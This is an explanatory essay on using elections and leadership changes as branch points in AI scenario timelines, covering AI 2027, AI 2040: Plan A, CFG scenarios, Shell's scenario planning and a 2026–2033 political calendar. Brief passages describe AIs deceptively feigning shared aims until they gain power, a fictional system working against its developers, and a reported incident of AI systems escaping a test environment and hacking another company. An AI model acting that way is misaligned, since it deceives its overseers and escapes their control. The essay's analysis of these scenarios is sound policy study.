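# Elections and leadership transitions as branch points in AI scenario timelines

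## What a branch point is, and why a known date makes an unusual one

A scenario timeline is a dated account of how AI development, and the response to it, might unfold. It starts from the present and describes, a month or a year at a time, what AI companies build, what governments do about it and what results. Forecasters, think tanks and government offices write these timelines so that people can explore a possible future before they have to act in it. Usually the account splits at some moment into two or more versions, and that moment is called a branch point. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has one branch point and two endings.

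Elections and leadership transitions are natural candidates for branch points. As of late 2026, the Chinese Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in 2027, Americans will elect a president on 7 November 2028, and European Union voters will choose a new Parliament in 2029, but nobody can say for certain who will hold power afterwards. A new leader or majority may change the rules on AI and how strictly officials enforce them. The part of a scenario timeline that elections could plausibly change is the governance trajectory, meaning the course that rules, enforcement and policy take over several years. But a known date can still be a poor place to split a scenario.

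### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim with a probability attached, such as "there is a 40% chance that this law passes by the end of 2029." In 2030 somebody can check whether the law passed, and by checking many such forecasts they can work out how good the forecaster is. A scenario is a story that links many claims in sequence.

Each added detail makes the whole timeline less likely. If a timeline contains ten independent details, each 80% likely (again illustrative), the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, agreed that the team had put down what it thought most likely on the main points and then filled in specifics it knew to be unlikely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding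 up its own improvement) moved to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

People disagree about whether a scenario should try to predict the future at all. Much of the method comes from the oil company Shell, where scenario planning was never really about prediction, according to a history of the practice in Harvard Business Review (2013). *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) describes a forecast as one path out of the present and scenarios as several paths to different futures, and says that scenarios are not projections, predictions or preferences. Recent AI scenarios break that rule. *AI 2027* has the stated goal of predictive accuracy, while the same team's later *AI 2040: Plan A* depicts what the team thinks should happen, according to Rodriguez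 and Cox. Readers therefore have to find out whether each timeline's branches are meant to be likely, merely possible or desirable.

Forecasts and scenarios overlap at the branch point. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain that a bare 20% forecast gives a decision-maker little information about whether a given action would change that probability. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how the trajectory would change if a particular event happened. A branch combines a conditional question of this kind with a story about what follows.

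### A tree with one election in it

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A country votes in November 2028. The outcome probabilities are 55% that party A wins and 45% that party B wins. The policy of interest is a law that requires a licence to train the largest AI models. The legislature passes the law within two years with probability 50% if A wins and 20% if B wins. The policy gap is the difference, 30 percentage points.

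Following each path to its end gives four futures:

- A wins and the law passes: 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5%
- A wins and the law fails: 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5%
- B wins and the law passes: 0.45 × 0.20 = 9%
- B wins and the law fails: 0.45 × 0.80 = 36%

The law passes in two of these futures, with a total probability of 36.5%. That is the correct single forecast before the vote, but once the result is known, the chance will be either 50% or 20%. A timeline that continues past November 2028 as a single account has to pick one winner or average the two outcomes into a country partway to licensing. Neither is much use to someone who has to prepare for both outcomes.

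The tree also shows that the licensing law remains uncertain after the election. It has a 50% chance of passing if A wins and a 20% chance if B wins, and the legislature's own vote is a second, later branch point. A writer who has licensing follow if A wins but not if B wins has changed those odds to 100% and zero without saying so.

Election day and the inauguration the following January occur on both branches. Events that occur on every branch are milestones, which help date the story but do not divide it. The same event can be a milestone in one timeline and a branch point in another, depending on what the writer lets happen next. If a writer keeps the same general secretary in office after the 2027 congress in every continuation, the congress is a milestone in that timeline, however important it is to China. Likewise, an AI system that can do most of the work of AI research is a milestone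 if every branch reaches it, even in different years, and a branch point if one branch never does.

Writers have a practical reason to be strict about this, since each branch point multiplies the number of stories. Two outcomes at each of three elections make eight stories, and adding one yes-or-no law after each election makes sixty-four. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), began with nine yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether AI systems speed up AI research at least threefold, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG threw out combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into ten main narratives. It folded a variation into another story when the variation did not change what the story implied for decisions. Scenarios that began alike kept the same opening text until a branch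 point, which CFG calls a distinctive event. CFG chose not to put probabilities on its branches, for fear of drawing attention to which was likelier and away from the decisions that lead to each. That is a reasonable choice for a set of stories to discuss, but readers can't work out how much any one split matters without numbers like the ones in the small tree.

### What is already determined and what is not

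Pierre Wack, who ran the business environment side of Shell's planning from 1971 to 1981, separated the predetermined elements of the future from the uncertain ones, a distinction that is useful for thinking about political dates. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, defined predetermined elements as events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Because the water is already on its way, anyone who knows of the rain knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later and at Benares two days after that.

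Burt and Wright's *Pre-determined elements in the business environment* quotes the definition without the clause "or almost certainly will". In that form it covers only things that have already happened, which excludes an election in 2028. With the clause restored, the holding of the election counts as predetermined in any country where nobody seriously doubts that the vote will take place. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* also reads the idea this way, and lists scheduled events as one of four kinds of predetermined outcome, along with demographic trends, economic reactions and the reversal of trends that cannot last. Its example is the American mortgages of 2005 and 2006 whose low introductory rates ran out three years later. A planner could have known from the calendar that something bad was due in 2008.

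The contracts for those mortgages set both the date and the rough direction of the consequences, whereas the law sets an election's date but leaves the result open. This mixture of Wack's two categories makes an election an unusual branch point, because a writer can know years ahead exactly when the story may split without knowing which way it will go. A scheduled transition is a possible change of leader or governing majority on a date that law or custom fixes in advance. An unscheduled transition comes through a death, an illness, a resignation, a removal, a party revolt or a coup, and a writer knows neither when it will come nor, often, who will take over.

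| Event | When it comes | What comes of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flood downstream after rain in the hills | Known almost to the day | Known |
| Election | Known years ahead | Open |
| Oil-price rise, as Shell's planners saw it in 1973 | Open | Direction known, size open |
| Sudden death of a leader | Open | Often open |

An unscheduled transition may also not happen at all within the years the timeline covers, an uncertainty the table leaves out. Over a long enough period, though, some change of leader is close to certain. Wack illustrates this kind of risk with a Filipino who builds a roof carefully because typhoons are frequent and the only uncertainty is when one will hit it.

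Political scientist John Kingdon drew a similar distinction in a 1984 book on how issues reach the agenda in Washington. He called the brief openings in which a new policy can get a hearing "policy windows", and noted that some open on schedule and some do not. His examples, quoted in Howlett (1998), *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, put elections in both groups. The predictable windows include the renewal of an expiring law and regular cycles of various kinds, while the unpredictable ones include an airliner crash and a "fluky election" that unexpectedly turns out the people in charge. Elections fall into both groups because the vote is predictable even when the turnover is not.

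Howlett tested the idea on Canada, counting how often members of the federal parliament mentioned six issues, from acid rain to capital punishment, between 1977 and 1992. Mentions rose both in the run-up to elections and just after them. The correlation was 0.25 when mentions led the election by six months and 0.21 when they lagged it. These correlations are modest, cover only six issues, and measure talk rather than law. Canadian prime ministers of the period could also choose the day of the vote within a five-year limit. Still, the results suggest that elections have some effects because people see them coming, whoever wins. A scenario tree can hide these effects, which belong in the shared account before the split. Only effects that depend on the winner belong on the branches.

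A known date can also mislead, as Wack's own work shows. In September 1972 his team showed Shell's management a family of scenarios in which the oil supply broke down. They dated the breakdown to 1975, when the Teheran price agreement was due to be renegotiated. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, after the oil embargo. The planners had foreseen the event but given it the wrong date, apparently because the renegotiation was already on the calendar. Wack's admission of this is more credible because he is otherwise describing his own success. By the time of the embargo, the team's 1973 scenarios already treated the disruption as certain and its timing as unknown. The team simulated the shock before, during and after a cyclical downturn in the economy, which led Shell to prepare for a much worse slump than it would otherwise have expected.

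### Four questions to ask of a date

Wack had another complaint that applies to elections. Shell's first experiment, in France, combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether the government would liberalise its oil regime. The four resulting scenarios didn't help anyone make decisions because they only restated uncertainties managers already knew about. An election is also an obvious uncertainty, so splitting a timeline at every vote would repeat the French exercise with more branches. A scheduled date therefore needs to pass a test of four questions before it is treated as a branch point.

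1. Is the outcome open? If party A in the small tree had a 98% chance of winning (illustrative), the chance of the licensing law before the vote would be 49.4%, and news of A's victory would lift it to 50%. A writer could put A's victory into the shared account and lose almost nothing, unless B's victory would be so drastic that even a 2% chance of it deserves a page.

2. Does AI policy differ by outcome? If the law were 36% likely under one party and 37% under the other (illustrative), the two branches would tell one story with different names in it. A change of government is also only one of the things that a new policy needs. In Kingdon's account, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) restates it, a recognised problem and a workable proposal have to be there at the same moment.

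3. Does the date come in time to affect AI development? Government choices probably matter more in some years than in others. The stretch in which they do most to fix what happens later is the decisive period, and forecasters disagree about when it falls. Writing in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues noted that some credible forecasters put artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, one to four years away, and that events might then overtake much of the preparation that governments have in mind. A vote also takes time to turn into policy. An American president takes office about ten weeks after election day, and new laws come later still.

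4. Is something unscheduled likely to overtake it? A leader may die or fall before the end of the term, or an accident or a war may force the government's hand, so that the choice the writer has saved for election day comes early, and to somebody else. The oil disruption that Shell's 1972 scenarios placed in 1975 came in 1973.

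## How published AI scenarios have used elections

The best-known AI scenarios rarely branch on elections. *AI 2027* branches on a committee vote, and a US presidential election follows a year later in one of its two endings. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the same team, devotes a chapter to the 2028 presidential campaign but never names the winner. CFG's scenarios seem to diverge mostly because of the state of the technology. Elections appear in these scenarios mostly as a result of AI policy or as an occasion to debate it.

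### AI 2027: a committee votes before the country does

Kokotajlo and his co-writers wrote *AI 2027* forwards from the present, one period at a time, asking at each step what would happen next until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. In the ending they reached, the race to build superhuman AI continues. They then wrote a second branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. For the branch point, they needed a decision before the bad ending that could plausibly have gone the other way, rather than the moment when the future was most open.

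That decision comes in October 2027. A fictional company called OpenBrain is using a very capable AI system to do its research, and its staff have found signs that the system is working against them. A joint committee of government officials and company executives has to choose between carrying on and slowing down. It votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so the outcome depends on two people's votes. Voters have no direct part in the decision, but the officials sit on the committee because of who won the presidency in November 2024, five months before the scenario came out. The election that matters most to the branch point is therefore part of the history that both endings share.

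The scenario's major Chinese decision similarly comes from a sitting leader who changes his mind at a time not set by the political calendar. In mid-2026 the general secretary, who has long been suspicious of software companies, gives in to party hawks who warn him that he can't ignore the AI race any longer. He begins nationalising Chinese AI research, and almost half of the country's AI-relevant computing power goes to a single collective. The party congress due in 2027 would come too late to explain his decision.

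The slowdown ending does include an election. In March 2028 the vice president, who is running for president, trails in the polls. By September, after the United States has made a deal with China, he leads by five points, and in November he wins. The deal helps decide the election, whereas a branch on an election assumes that the result shapes AI policy. In a scenario tree, the probability of each outcome in November 2028 would therefore have to depend on the committee's decision a year earlier.

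Because the vice president wins, the story doesn't cover whether a new president from the other party would have kept the deal, renegotiated it or abandoned it. That is probably the more useful question for someone judging whether an AI agreement can last. The other party could plausibly have won, even with the vice president five points ahead in September.

The November 2028 election matters much less in the race ending, whoever is on the ballot. On a podcast from the legal-affairs publication Lawfare in August 2026, Kokotajlo described how the AIs in that ending pretend to share their makers' aims until people have given them enough hard power that they can stop pretending. After that, a new president would not have the control that normally comes with the office. The third of the four questions, whether the date comes in time, therefore has a different answer in each ending.

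### AI 2040: an election without a named winner

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, comes much closer to using an election as a branch point. In the story, superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) arrives in 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's guide to the 90-page *AI 2040*, lists its chapters by year. In 2027 ("The Writing on the Wall"), the Congress elected in the 2026 midterms passes an AI Transparency Act that doesn't fundamentally change the situation. In 2028 ("AI on the Ballot"), AI is the biggest issue of the presidential race, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. The 2029 chapter is called "Choose a Path".

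In the scenario, both candidates keep getting questions about AI and "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail." Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team isn't confident about any of this. But he argued that even if present trends slow down, by 2028 AI companies would be the largest in the world and would spend more on data centres than the military budget, and that it would be odd if candidates had nothing to say about that.

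The candidates debate a flowchart whose first question is whether the country wants to race through an intelligence explosion, putting AIs in charge of more and more things faster than China can. Answering yes, or that there is no choice, leads to three plans that don't rely on a deal with China, and answering no leads to two that do. Kokotajlo said that the team leaves it ambiguous who wins, and that the winner then carries out whatever policy they argued for. The following table gives Hamamoto's account of how each plan begins and the range of odds that five of the authors gave it.

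| Plan | What the president does | What follows | Odds that it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D, race | Promises light-touch regulation | Companies automate AI research at full speed; superintelligence in early 2031 | 25–50% |
| C, burn the lead | Promises strong regulation, talks to chief executives and to China for a year | Talks fail over inspections; a short pause by the leading company does not last | 10–20% (8–25% for a version with domestic regulation) |
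| B, fight China | Announces a US-led coalition and merges the main AI companies' work into one project | Cyberattacks, then physical sabotage; by 2031 a choice between handing over to AIs and risking war | 8–15% |
| A, verified slowdown | Proposes international cooperation | China accepts, and the two countries inspect each other's data centres | 3–15% |
| S, shut it down | Seeks a worldwide moratorium | China agrees, and frontier development stops | No separate figure |

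The split therefore falls on a president's choice in 2029, after an election decides who that president will be. The chapter on Plan C ends by referring readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and the chapter on Plan D ends by referring them to the race ending. These references join the two scenarios into one tree with five branches, in which the two futures that a ten-person committee chose between in 2027 become two of the president's options.

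The odds are for the plans, not the candidates. All five authors who gave estimates think Plan D is the most likely path, so the story follows a branch that its own writers consider improbable. They do this to test the plan, a method Kokotajlo calls "scenario scrutiny". He argues that many ambitious plans for AI fall apart when somebody writes out in detail how they would be carried out, so a plan's advocates should write that story themselves. The story can test the plan's details only if somebody in it adopts the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, acknowledges that America makes only good choices "by narrative fiat", while other countries still have to behave believably and will thwart America where they have an incentive to. A "wise statesman president" then makes the offer to China.

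The document probably leaves the winner unnamed because its intended readers are American policymakers, and a story in which one party saves the world would alienate those in the other party. (This is an inference; on the podcast Kokotajlo said only that the winner's identity wasn't the point.) But this choice also leaves out how the possible winners' policies would differ. One Astral Codex Ten commenter cited the old line that only Nixon could go to China and argued that a deal like Plan A would need a right-wing president.

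Suppose the reader is right and, for illustration, that two candidates have an even chance of winning. One would reach a deal with China with probability 15%, the other with probability 5%. Before the vote, the chance of a deal is 10%, which is within the range given for Plan A. The election result raises or lowers it by five points. The difference between 15% and 5% is large for anyone deciding whether to spend the following year preparing inspection equipment, and a scenario with an unnamed president can't show it.

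The campaign may also focus on issues that don't separate the five plans, which differ mainly on how fast to go and what to do about China. Paul Roetzer, who runs the AI firm SmarterX, fully expects AI to dominate the 2028 election. His reasons, given in SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, are the economy, energy, where to build data centres, and which foreign entities may invest in American companies. Those are good reasons, but an election about AI's effect on electricity prices and jobs could still give the winner no mandate for any of the five plans.

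A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement criticizes the same weak point. The reader writes that politicians see AI and China as separate issues, while the scenario assumes the country's leaders will have connected them by 2028, as AI safety researchers do. The reader also expects candidates to try to outdo one another's promises, so that the simplest promise wins, and that may be a government takeover of the AI companies. The reader's claim that the scenario leaves out this option is a little unfair, since Plan B merges the companies' staff, computing power and algorithms into one project that the president ultimately controls. But Plan B does this as part of a fight with China, while the reader has in mind voters who simply dislike AI companies.

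Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the critic Richard Ngo may be right that the team's constant talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful way of seeing the problem.

Kokotajlo has also changed his odds without an election. In July 2026 OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Afterwards he raised his probability for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his probability for Plan D from 30% to 20%. He also found it encouraging that about a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. One person's estimates are weak evidence about what a government will do. But his ten-point cut to Plan D, the most likely branch, came more than two years before the vote and is as large as the gap between the two candidates in the example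 above.

### Whether a mandate is enough

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman criticises how *AI 2040* uses its election. He accepts that the scenario is a recommendation, but argues that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political transformation on which the policy depends. In the story, an alarmed president picks a strategy and then quickly compels private companies to obey, reorganises their computing infrastructure, negotiates mutual inspections and commits the country for a decade. As Friedman puts it, "An election mandate is not an administrative apparatus." In reality, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts rule on property and constitutional claims, agencies have overlapping powers, states influence energy and construction, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent.

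Friedman bases this on a claim about state capacity, a government's ability to get things done. He argues that this ability is specific to particular tasks, so being good at some tasks doesn't let a government do others, however frightened it is. China is good at directing companies and allocating land and power, but bad at independent auditing and honest disclosure. The United States has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise, but is much less able to direct companies quickly. Plan A needs each country to acquire the other's strengths. The scenario tries to make up for a lack of government expertise by publishing AI research so that outside evaluators can check it. Friedman replies that this solves part of the government's knowledge problem but doesn't give it the legal authority or the means of enforcement.

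The schedule strengthens his case. The new president takes office only in January 2029. In Hamamoto's summary, by the end of that year the two countries have declared their main purchases and sales of computing hardware, sent inspectors to each other's sites, paused all new training runs and begun fitting data centres with monitoring devices, and most of the world has joined the agreement. As Friedman reads the project's own assessment, many of the essential verification systems do not exist yet.

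The scenario's defenders can answer that, under its fiat, America makes only good choices, so Congress passes the laws and the Senate consents. That seems fair, and it deals with most of the obstacles that come from someone refusing. But a good choice made in January 2029 can't produce a trained corps of inspectors by the summer, because that capacity comes from choices made years earlier. The fiat would have to begin before the election, under the previous president, in the part of the scenario that every branch shares.

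Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gives another answer. It responds to the objection that nothing like this will ever happen with "Not with that attitude," followed by advice to start working on an alternative. That addresses the charge that Plan A is unlikely, but not Friedman's charge that the steps between the election and the agreement are missing.

The team's later statements come closer to answering him, although they don't mention him by name. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regretted a story in which nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, partly because it may be easier to achieve and partly because China is more likely to join a system that already works in the United States. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he adds that slowing the United States would also slow China, because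 Chinese companies build on American progress.

In August 2026 the team published tentative proposals along these lines. One would reserve a minimum share of computing power, perhaps 70%, for serving outside customers. Another would allow companies to automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. A September summary for policymakers recommended more AI expertise in government and research on verification. Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. The two sides still disagree sharply about the grand bargain, but they now agree on much of what should happen before it.

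This revision matters more for a timeline than the dispute does. If domestic regulation comes first, the 2028 election no longer decides everything. The Congress and president already in office make some of the choices, and the 2028 winner may or may not inherit a working regulatory system.

Friedman's remark about changes of leader also applies to the elections after 2028. An agreement meant to last from 2029 to 2040 has to survive new presidential terms in 2033 and 2037. Friedman reports that the authors estimate about a 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. Spread evenly, that is a risk of roughly 6% a year. If all of the risk fell on the two inaugurations instead, each would carry about 28%. Both calculations are illustrative, and the truth is presumably somewhere between them. In a scenario tree, the first gives a steady risk with no particular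 date, while the second gives two major branch points, in 2033 and 2037.

Alexander's precedents are mixed. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years and broke down when a president elected after its signing withdrew the United States. The START and New START arms treaties held for decades, through many changes of leader, until Russia suspended New START in 2023 during the war in Ukraine.

### Scenarios that turn on the technology

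*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios written for European policymakers. They range from a new AI winter (a collapse of interest and investment) to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose scenarios that were plausible and different from one another, so that officials can test a policy against all five and see where it fails.

Government policy still changes in these scenarios. In one passage of the Centre for Future Generations narratives, set in late 2025, general-purpose AI agents disappoint, companies run short of good training data, and money for large data centres becomes harder to find. European governments, which had already increased their AI investments after the 2025 AI Action Summit, see a chance to catch up and announce further investment. The summit, a scheduled political event, is part of the background, while the data shortage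 creates the opportunity. Most European governments would probably respond in much the same way, whichever parties were in power.

That simplification is reasonable for a reader in Brussels who wants to know whether a rule would hold up in an AI winter, but less useful for one who wants to know whether the rule will survive the next European elections. If a new majority would repeal the rule, it may not exist in any of the five technological futures it was tested against.

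### What each kind of split hides

*AI 2027* branches on a decision, a 6–4 committee vote. This kind of branch point is the easiest to learn from because it shows particular people what they could do differently, and anyone who might one day sit on such a committee can imagine being in the meeting. But it takes the committee's membership as given. A change of president in January 2025 or January 2029 could replace every official on the committee, and a reader who studies only the vote will not think about that.

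Scenarios that branch on AI capabilities, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, suit readers who have to react to the technology and can't steer it. These branches probably also cover more of the total uncertainty than any election does, because forecasters disagree widely about the speed of progress. But these scenarios tend to assume that the government stays the same and responds sensibly to whatever happens.

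A split near a political date, as in *AI 2040*, gives readers a deadline. People who want a particular AI policy in 2029 can work out from the story when they need a proposal ready and whom they have to convince. The risk is that a writer who wants a big decision will place it at an inauguration just because the date is on the calendar, as Shell's planners did when they tied their oil disruption to a scheduled negotiation. Alexander's account of the plot suggests that the date matters less than a series of alarming moments with new AI systems, which convince the government to act. He presents Plan A as something to have ready for a crisis, and such a crisis could come in 2027, under the president already in office, as easily as in 2029.

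None of these scenarios branches on who wins an election. The sample is small and two of the scenarios come from the same team, so this shouldn't be read as a considered judgment that winners don't matter. Simpler explanations are that naming a winner makes a document look partisan and that it is hard to guess what each candidate would do about AI years ahead.

War games might get around both problems, since players can take a role without anybody endorsing it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he hopes war games will be the next step beyond written scenarios. His example is the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans had their fleet wait to the north and wrecked the Japanese side. The planners dismissed the result because the Americans were not supposed to know about the attack, but the real American fleet then did much the same thing. An equivalent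 game for Plan A would need somebody to play the candidate who lost in 2028 and continue in that role through 2032.

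## The political calendar of the United States, China and the European Union

None of the published scenarios branches on who wins an election, so their writers never had to work out how soon a winner takes office and can change anything. A scenario with that kind of branch needs a political calendar, which lists the scheduled transitions and related fixed dates within the period it covers. The calendar below runs from December 2026 to March 2033. It includes votes in France, Germany and Taiwan because they could change policy in Brussels or Beijing. It also includes the dates when the remaining parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, begin to apply.

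| Date | What happens | How firm the date is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 December 2026 | EU bans begin on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent | In law |
| 3 January 2027 | US: the Congress elected in November 2026 begins its term | Constitution |
| 18 April and 2 May 2027 | France elects a president | Government confirmed it; formal decree due by 31 January |
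| End of June 2027 | China: the party finishes choosing its congress delegates | Party deadline |
| 2 August 2027 | EU: general-purpose AI models already on the market before August 2025 must comply with the AI Act | In law |
| Second half of 2027 | China: 21st party congress, then a new top leadership | Half-year official, day not announced |
| 2 December 2027 | EU: rules begin for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring | In law, but legislators have moved it once |
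| January 2028 | Taiwan elects a president | Custom; the current term ends on 20 May |
| Early to mid-2028 | US: primaries, then party conventions | States and parties set the days |
| March 2028 | China: the National People's Congress fills state posts | Custom, rarely broken |
| 2 August 2028 | EU: rules begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | In law, but legislators have moved it once |
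| About August 2028 | US: federal rules finished after this point become easy to repeal in 2029 | Depends on how many days Congress sits |
| 7 November 2028 | US: presidential and congressional elections | Federal law |
| 3 and 20 January 2029 | US: new Congress, then new president | Constitution |
| Early 2029 | Germany elects its parliament | Constitution, unless an early election comes first |
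| Around June 2029 | EU: European Parliament election | Season in law; governments settle the days |
| 2 August 2029 | EU: the Commission owes a review of the AI Act | In law |
| 31 October 2029 | EU: the Commission's term ends | Term firm, handover often late |
| Autumn 2030 and March 2031 | China: party proposal for the next five-year plan, then its approval | Custom |
| 5 November 2030 | US: midterm elections | Federal law |
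| Spring 2032 | France elects a president | Constitution, unless the president leaves early |
| Autumn 2032 | China: 22nd party congress | Party charter sets the year, custom the season |
| 2 November 2032 | US: presidential and congressional elections | Federal law |
| 20 January 2033 | US: presidential term begins | Constitution |
| March 2033 | China: the National People's Congress fills state posts | Custom |

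The American dates are the firmest. The Constitution ends congressional terms on 3 January and presidential terms on 20 January, and a federal statute sets elections for the Tuesday after the first Monday in November. Americans have voted for president on that day since 1848, including during the Civil War and both world wars.

China's dates come from the Communist Party's charter, its announcements and past practice. In October 2026 the Central Committee, the party's top 200 or so officials plus their alternates, decided to hold its 21st national congress in Beijing in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026). No official has named a day, but the last five congresses all opened in October or November, so a timeline can use either month without much risk. The National People's Congress, China's legislature,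 has opened on 5 March every year since 1998 except 2020, when the pandemic delayed it until May.

Legislators have already changed two of the dates written into the AI Act, so these dates are less firm than the American ones. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028. Whoever holds power in 2027 could try to postpone them again.

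### United States: from the primaries to the first laws

Donald Trump can't run again because the Constitution allows a president only two elected terms, so both parties will have a new candidate in 2028. State primaries and caucuses run from winter to about June, and party conventions confirm the nominees in summer. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* says two wide-open and bitter contests are nearly certain. It also predicts that both parties' direction will remain unclear until early to mid-2028, including whether Democrats embrace socialism and whether Republicans continue in Trump's style.

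On 7 November 2028 voters choose electors, who vote on 19 December. Congress counts those votes on 6 January 2029, and the new president takes office on 20 January, 74 days after the election. The outgoing president keeps every power of the office until then. Joe Biden's administration published worldwide export limits on AI chips a week before leaving office.

A new president can sign executive orders without Congress on the first afternoon in office, as Trump did in 2025 when he revoked Biden's order on AI. But these orders instruct federal agencies, and they can bind companies only where Congress has already given the president or an agency the power to do so. To write a binding rule, an agency usually has to publish a draft, take comments and then defend the result in court, which often takes more than a year.

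Undoing a recent rule can be much quicker. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress and president can cancel rules that agencies finished in roughly the last 60 working days of the previous Congress. The Senate needs only a simple majority, and the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again unless a new law allows it. The cut-off usually falls in the summer of an election year. If a scenario has the current administration finish an AI rule in October 2028 rather than March, the winners of the election could therefore use the Act to cancel it.

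A new US administration can issue orders faster than it can fill its posts. The Senate often votes on cabinet secretaries within weeks, but more than a thousand posts need its approval. Second- and third-tier posts, whose holders do much of the work on matters like chip exports, can stay empty for months.

Congress must pass any new federal law. Every new president since Bill Clinton in 1993 has started with his party in control of both chambers, sometimes only through the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. All of them except George W. Bush lost at least one chamber at the next midterm. If the pattern holds, the winner of the 2028 election will have a Congress controlled by their own party only from January 2029 to January 2031. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so even in those two years an AI law would probably need support from the other party.

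The midterm of 3 November 2026 illustrates what such elections can change. Democrats won both chambers, which will let them block the president's legislation, reject his appointees and investigate his administration, according to Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026). They will also share control of federal spending, so they can try to attach AI-related conditions to bills the president needs.

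Democrats cannot make AI law without the president. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) put Democrats and their allies at 54 Senate seats on 4 November, with two races uncalled. Even with both seats, they would be four short of the 60 votes that most bills need and eleven short of the 67 needed to override a veto. The president still signs executive orders, directs the agencies, decides on chip exports and negotiates with China.

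The AI Transparency Act that *AI 2040* places in 2027 would now need the agreement of a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. It could still pass, since the scenario's act doesn't change much and both sides might want to be seen doing something. A writer who starts a scenario in December 2026 should include the midterm result in the account that all its branches share.

Where a scenario timeline should split in 2028 depends on whether AI policy divides the two parties or divides each party internally. Suppose, for illustration, that each party is equally likely to nominate a supporter or an opponent of a licensing law, independently of the other, and that the November vote is a coin toss. Suppose also that the law has a 50% chance of passing under a supporter and a 10% chance under an opponent, so its chance before the primaries is 30%. There is a 25% chance that both parties nominate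 supporters, which raises the law's chance to 50% whoever wins in November, and a 25% chance that both nominate opponents, which lowers it to 10%. The November vote affects the law's chance of passing only in the other half of cases.

Under those assumptions, the nomination is a better place for the split than the election. Axios lends the assumptions some support, since it predicts that anti-AI candidates will emerge in both parties. But a nomination split needs at least three or four candidates, most of whom nobody can name with confidence in 2026, and half of the resulting scenarios follow someone who loses in November.

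If the parties do differ, the split belongs on election day. The date is certain, the result usually comes within days, and companies and foreign governments start adjusting to it at once. The main reason to wait until 20 January is that a crisis in December 2028 would fall to a president with a few weeks left and a successor with no authority yet, and both branches need to deal with that. A split at the new president's first acts, similar to the one in *AI 2040*, suits a writer who doesn't trust campaign promises.

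On balance, election day is the best default for an American branch point. A writer can place it earlier, at the nomination in the spring of 2028, if both primaries turn into fights about AI.

### China: an uncertain line-up under a familiar leader

Formally, delegates to a Chinese party congress elect a new Central Committee and a new discipline commission, which polices the party's members. The party has allotted 2,360 delegate seats for the next congress to 38 electoral units, which must fill them by the end of June 2027, according to Global Times' *CPC launches election of 2,360 delegates for 21st national congress*. Immediately after the congress, the new Central Committee holds its first plenum and appoints the country's top leaders: the general secretary, the Politburo of about two dozen, its Standing Committee (currently seven people) and the Central Military Commission, which commands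 the armed forces. In 2022 the new leaders appeared on stage the day after the delegates elected the committee, as participants recalled in CSIS's *Unpacking the 20th Party Congress*.

The party in effect chooses its leaders before the congress, in private. In *The Dictator's Dilemma toward the 21st Party Congress* (2025), the political scientist Guoguang Wu reconstructs the process from official accounts of the last congress. Xi Jinping, the general secretary, set up and headed a group to assess candidates in March 2021, nineteen months before that congress. The group sent out 45 teams, and those that went to the provinces interviewed more than 1,400 people each on average. Wu expects much the same process this time. He expects provincial party committees to change hands between autumn 2026 and summer 2027, the leadership to settle its lists of candidates in September 2027, and a last plenum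 to endorse them on the eve of the congress.

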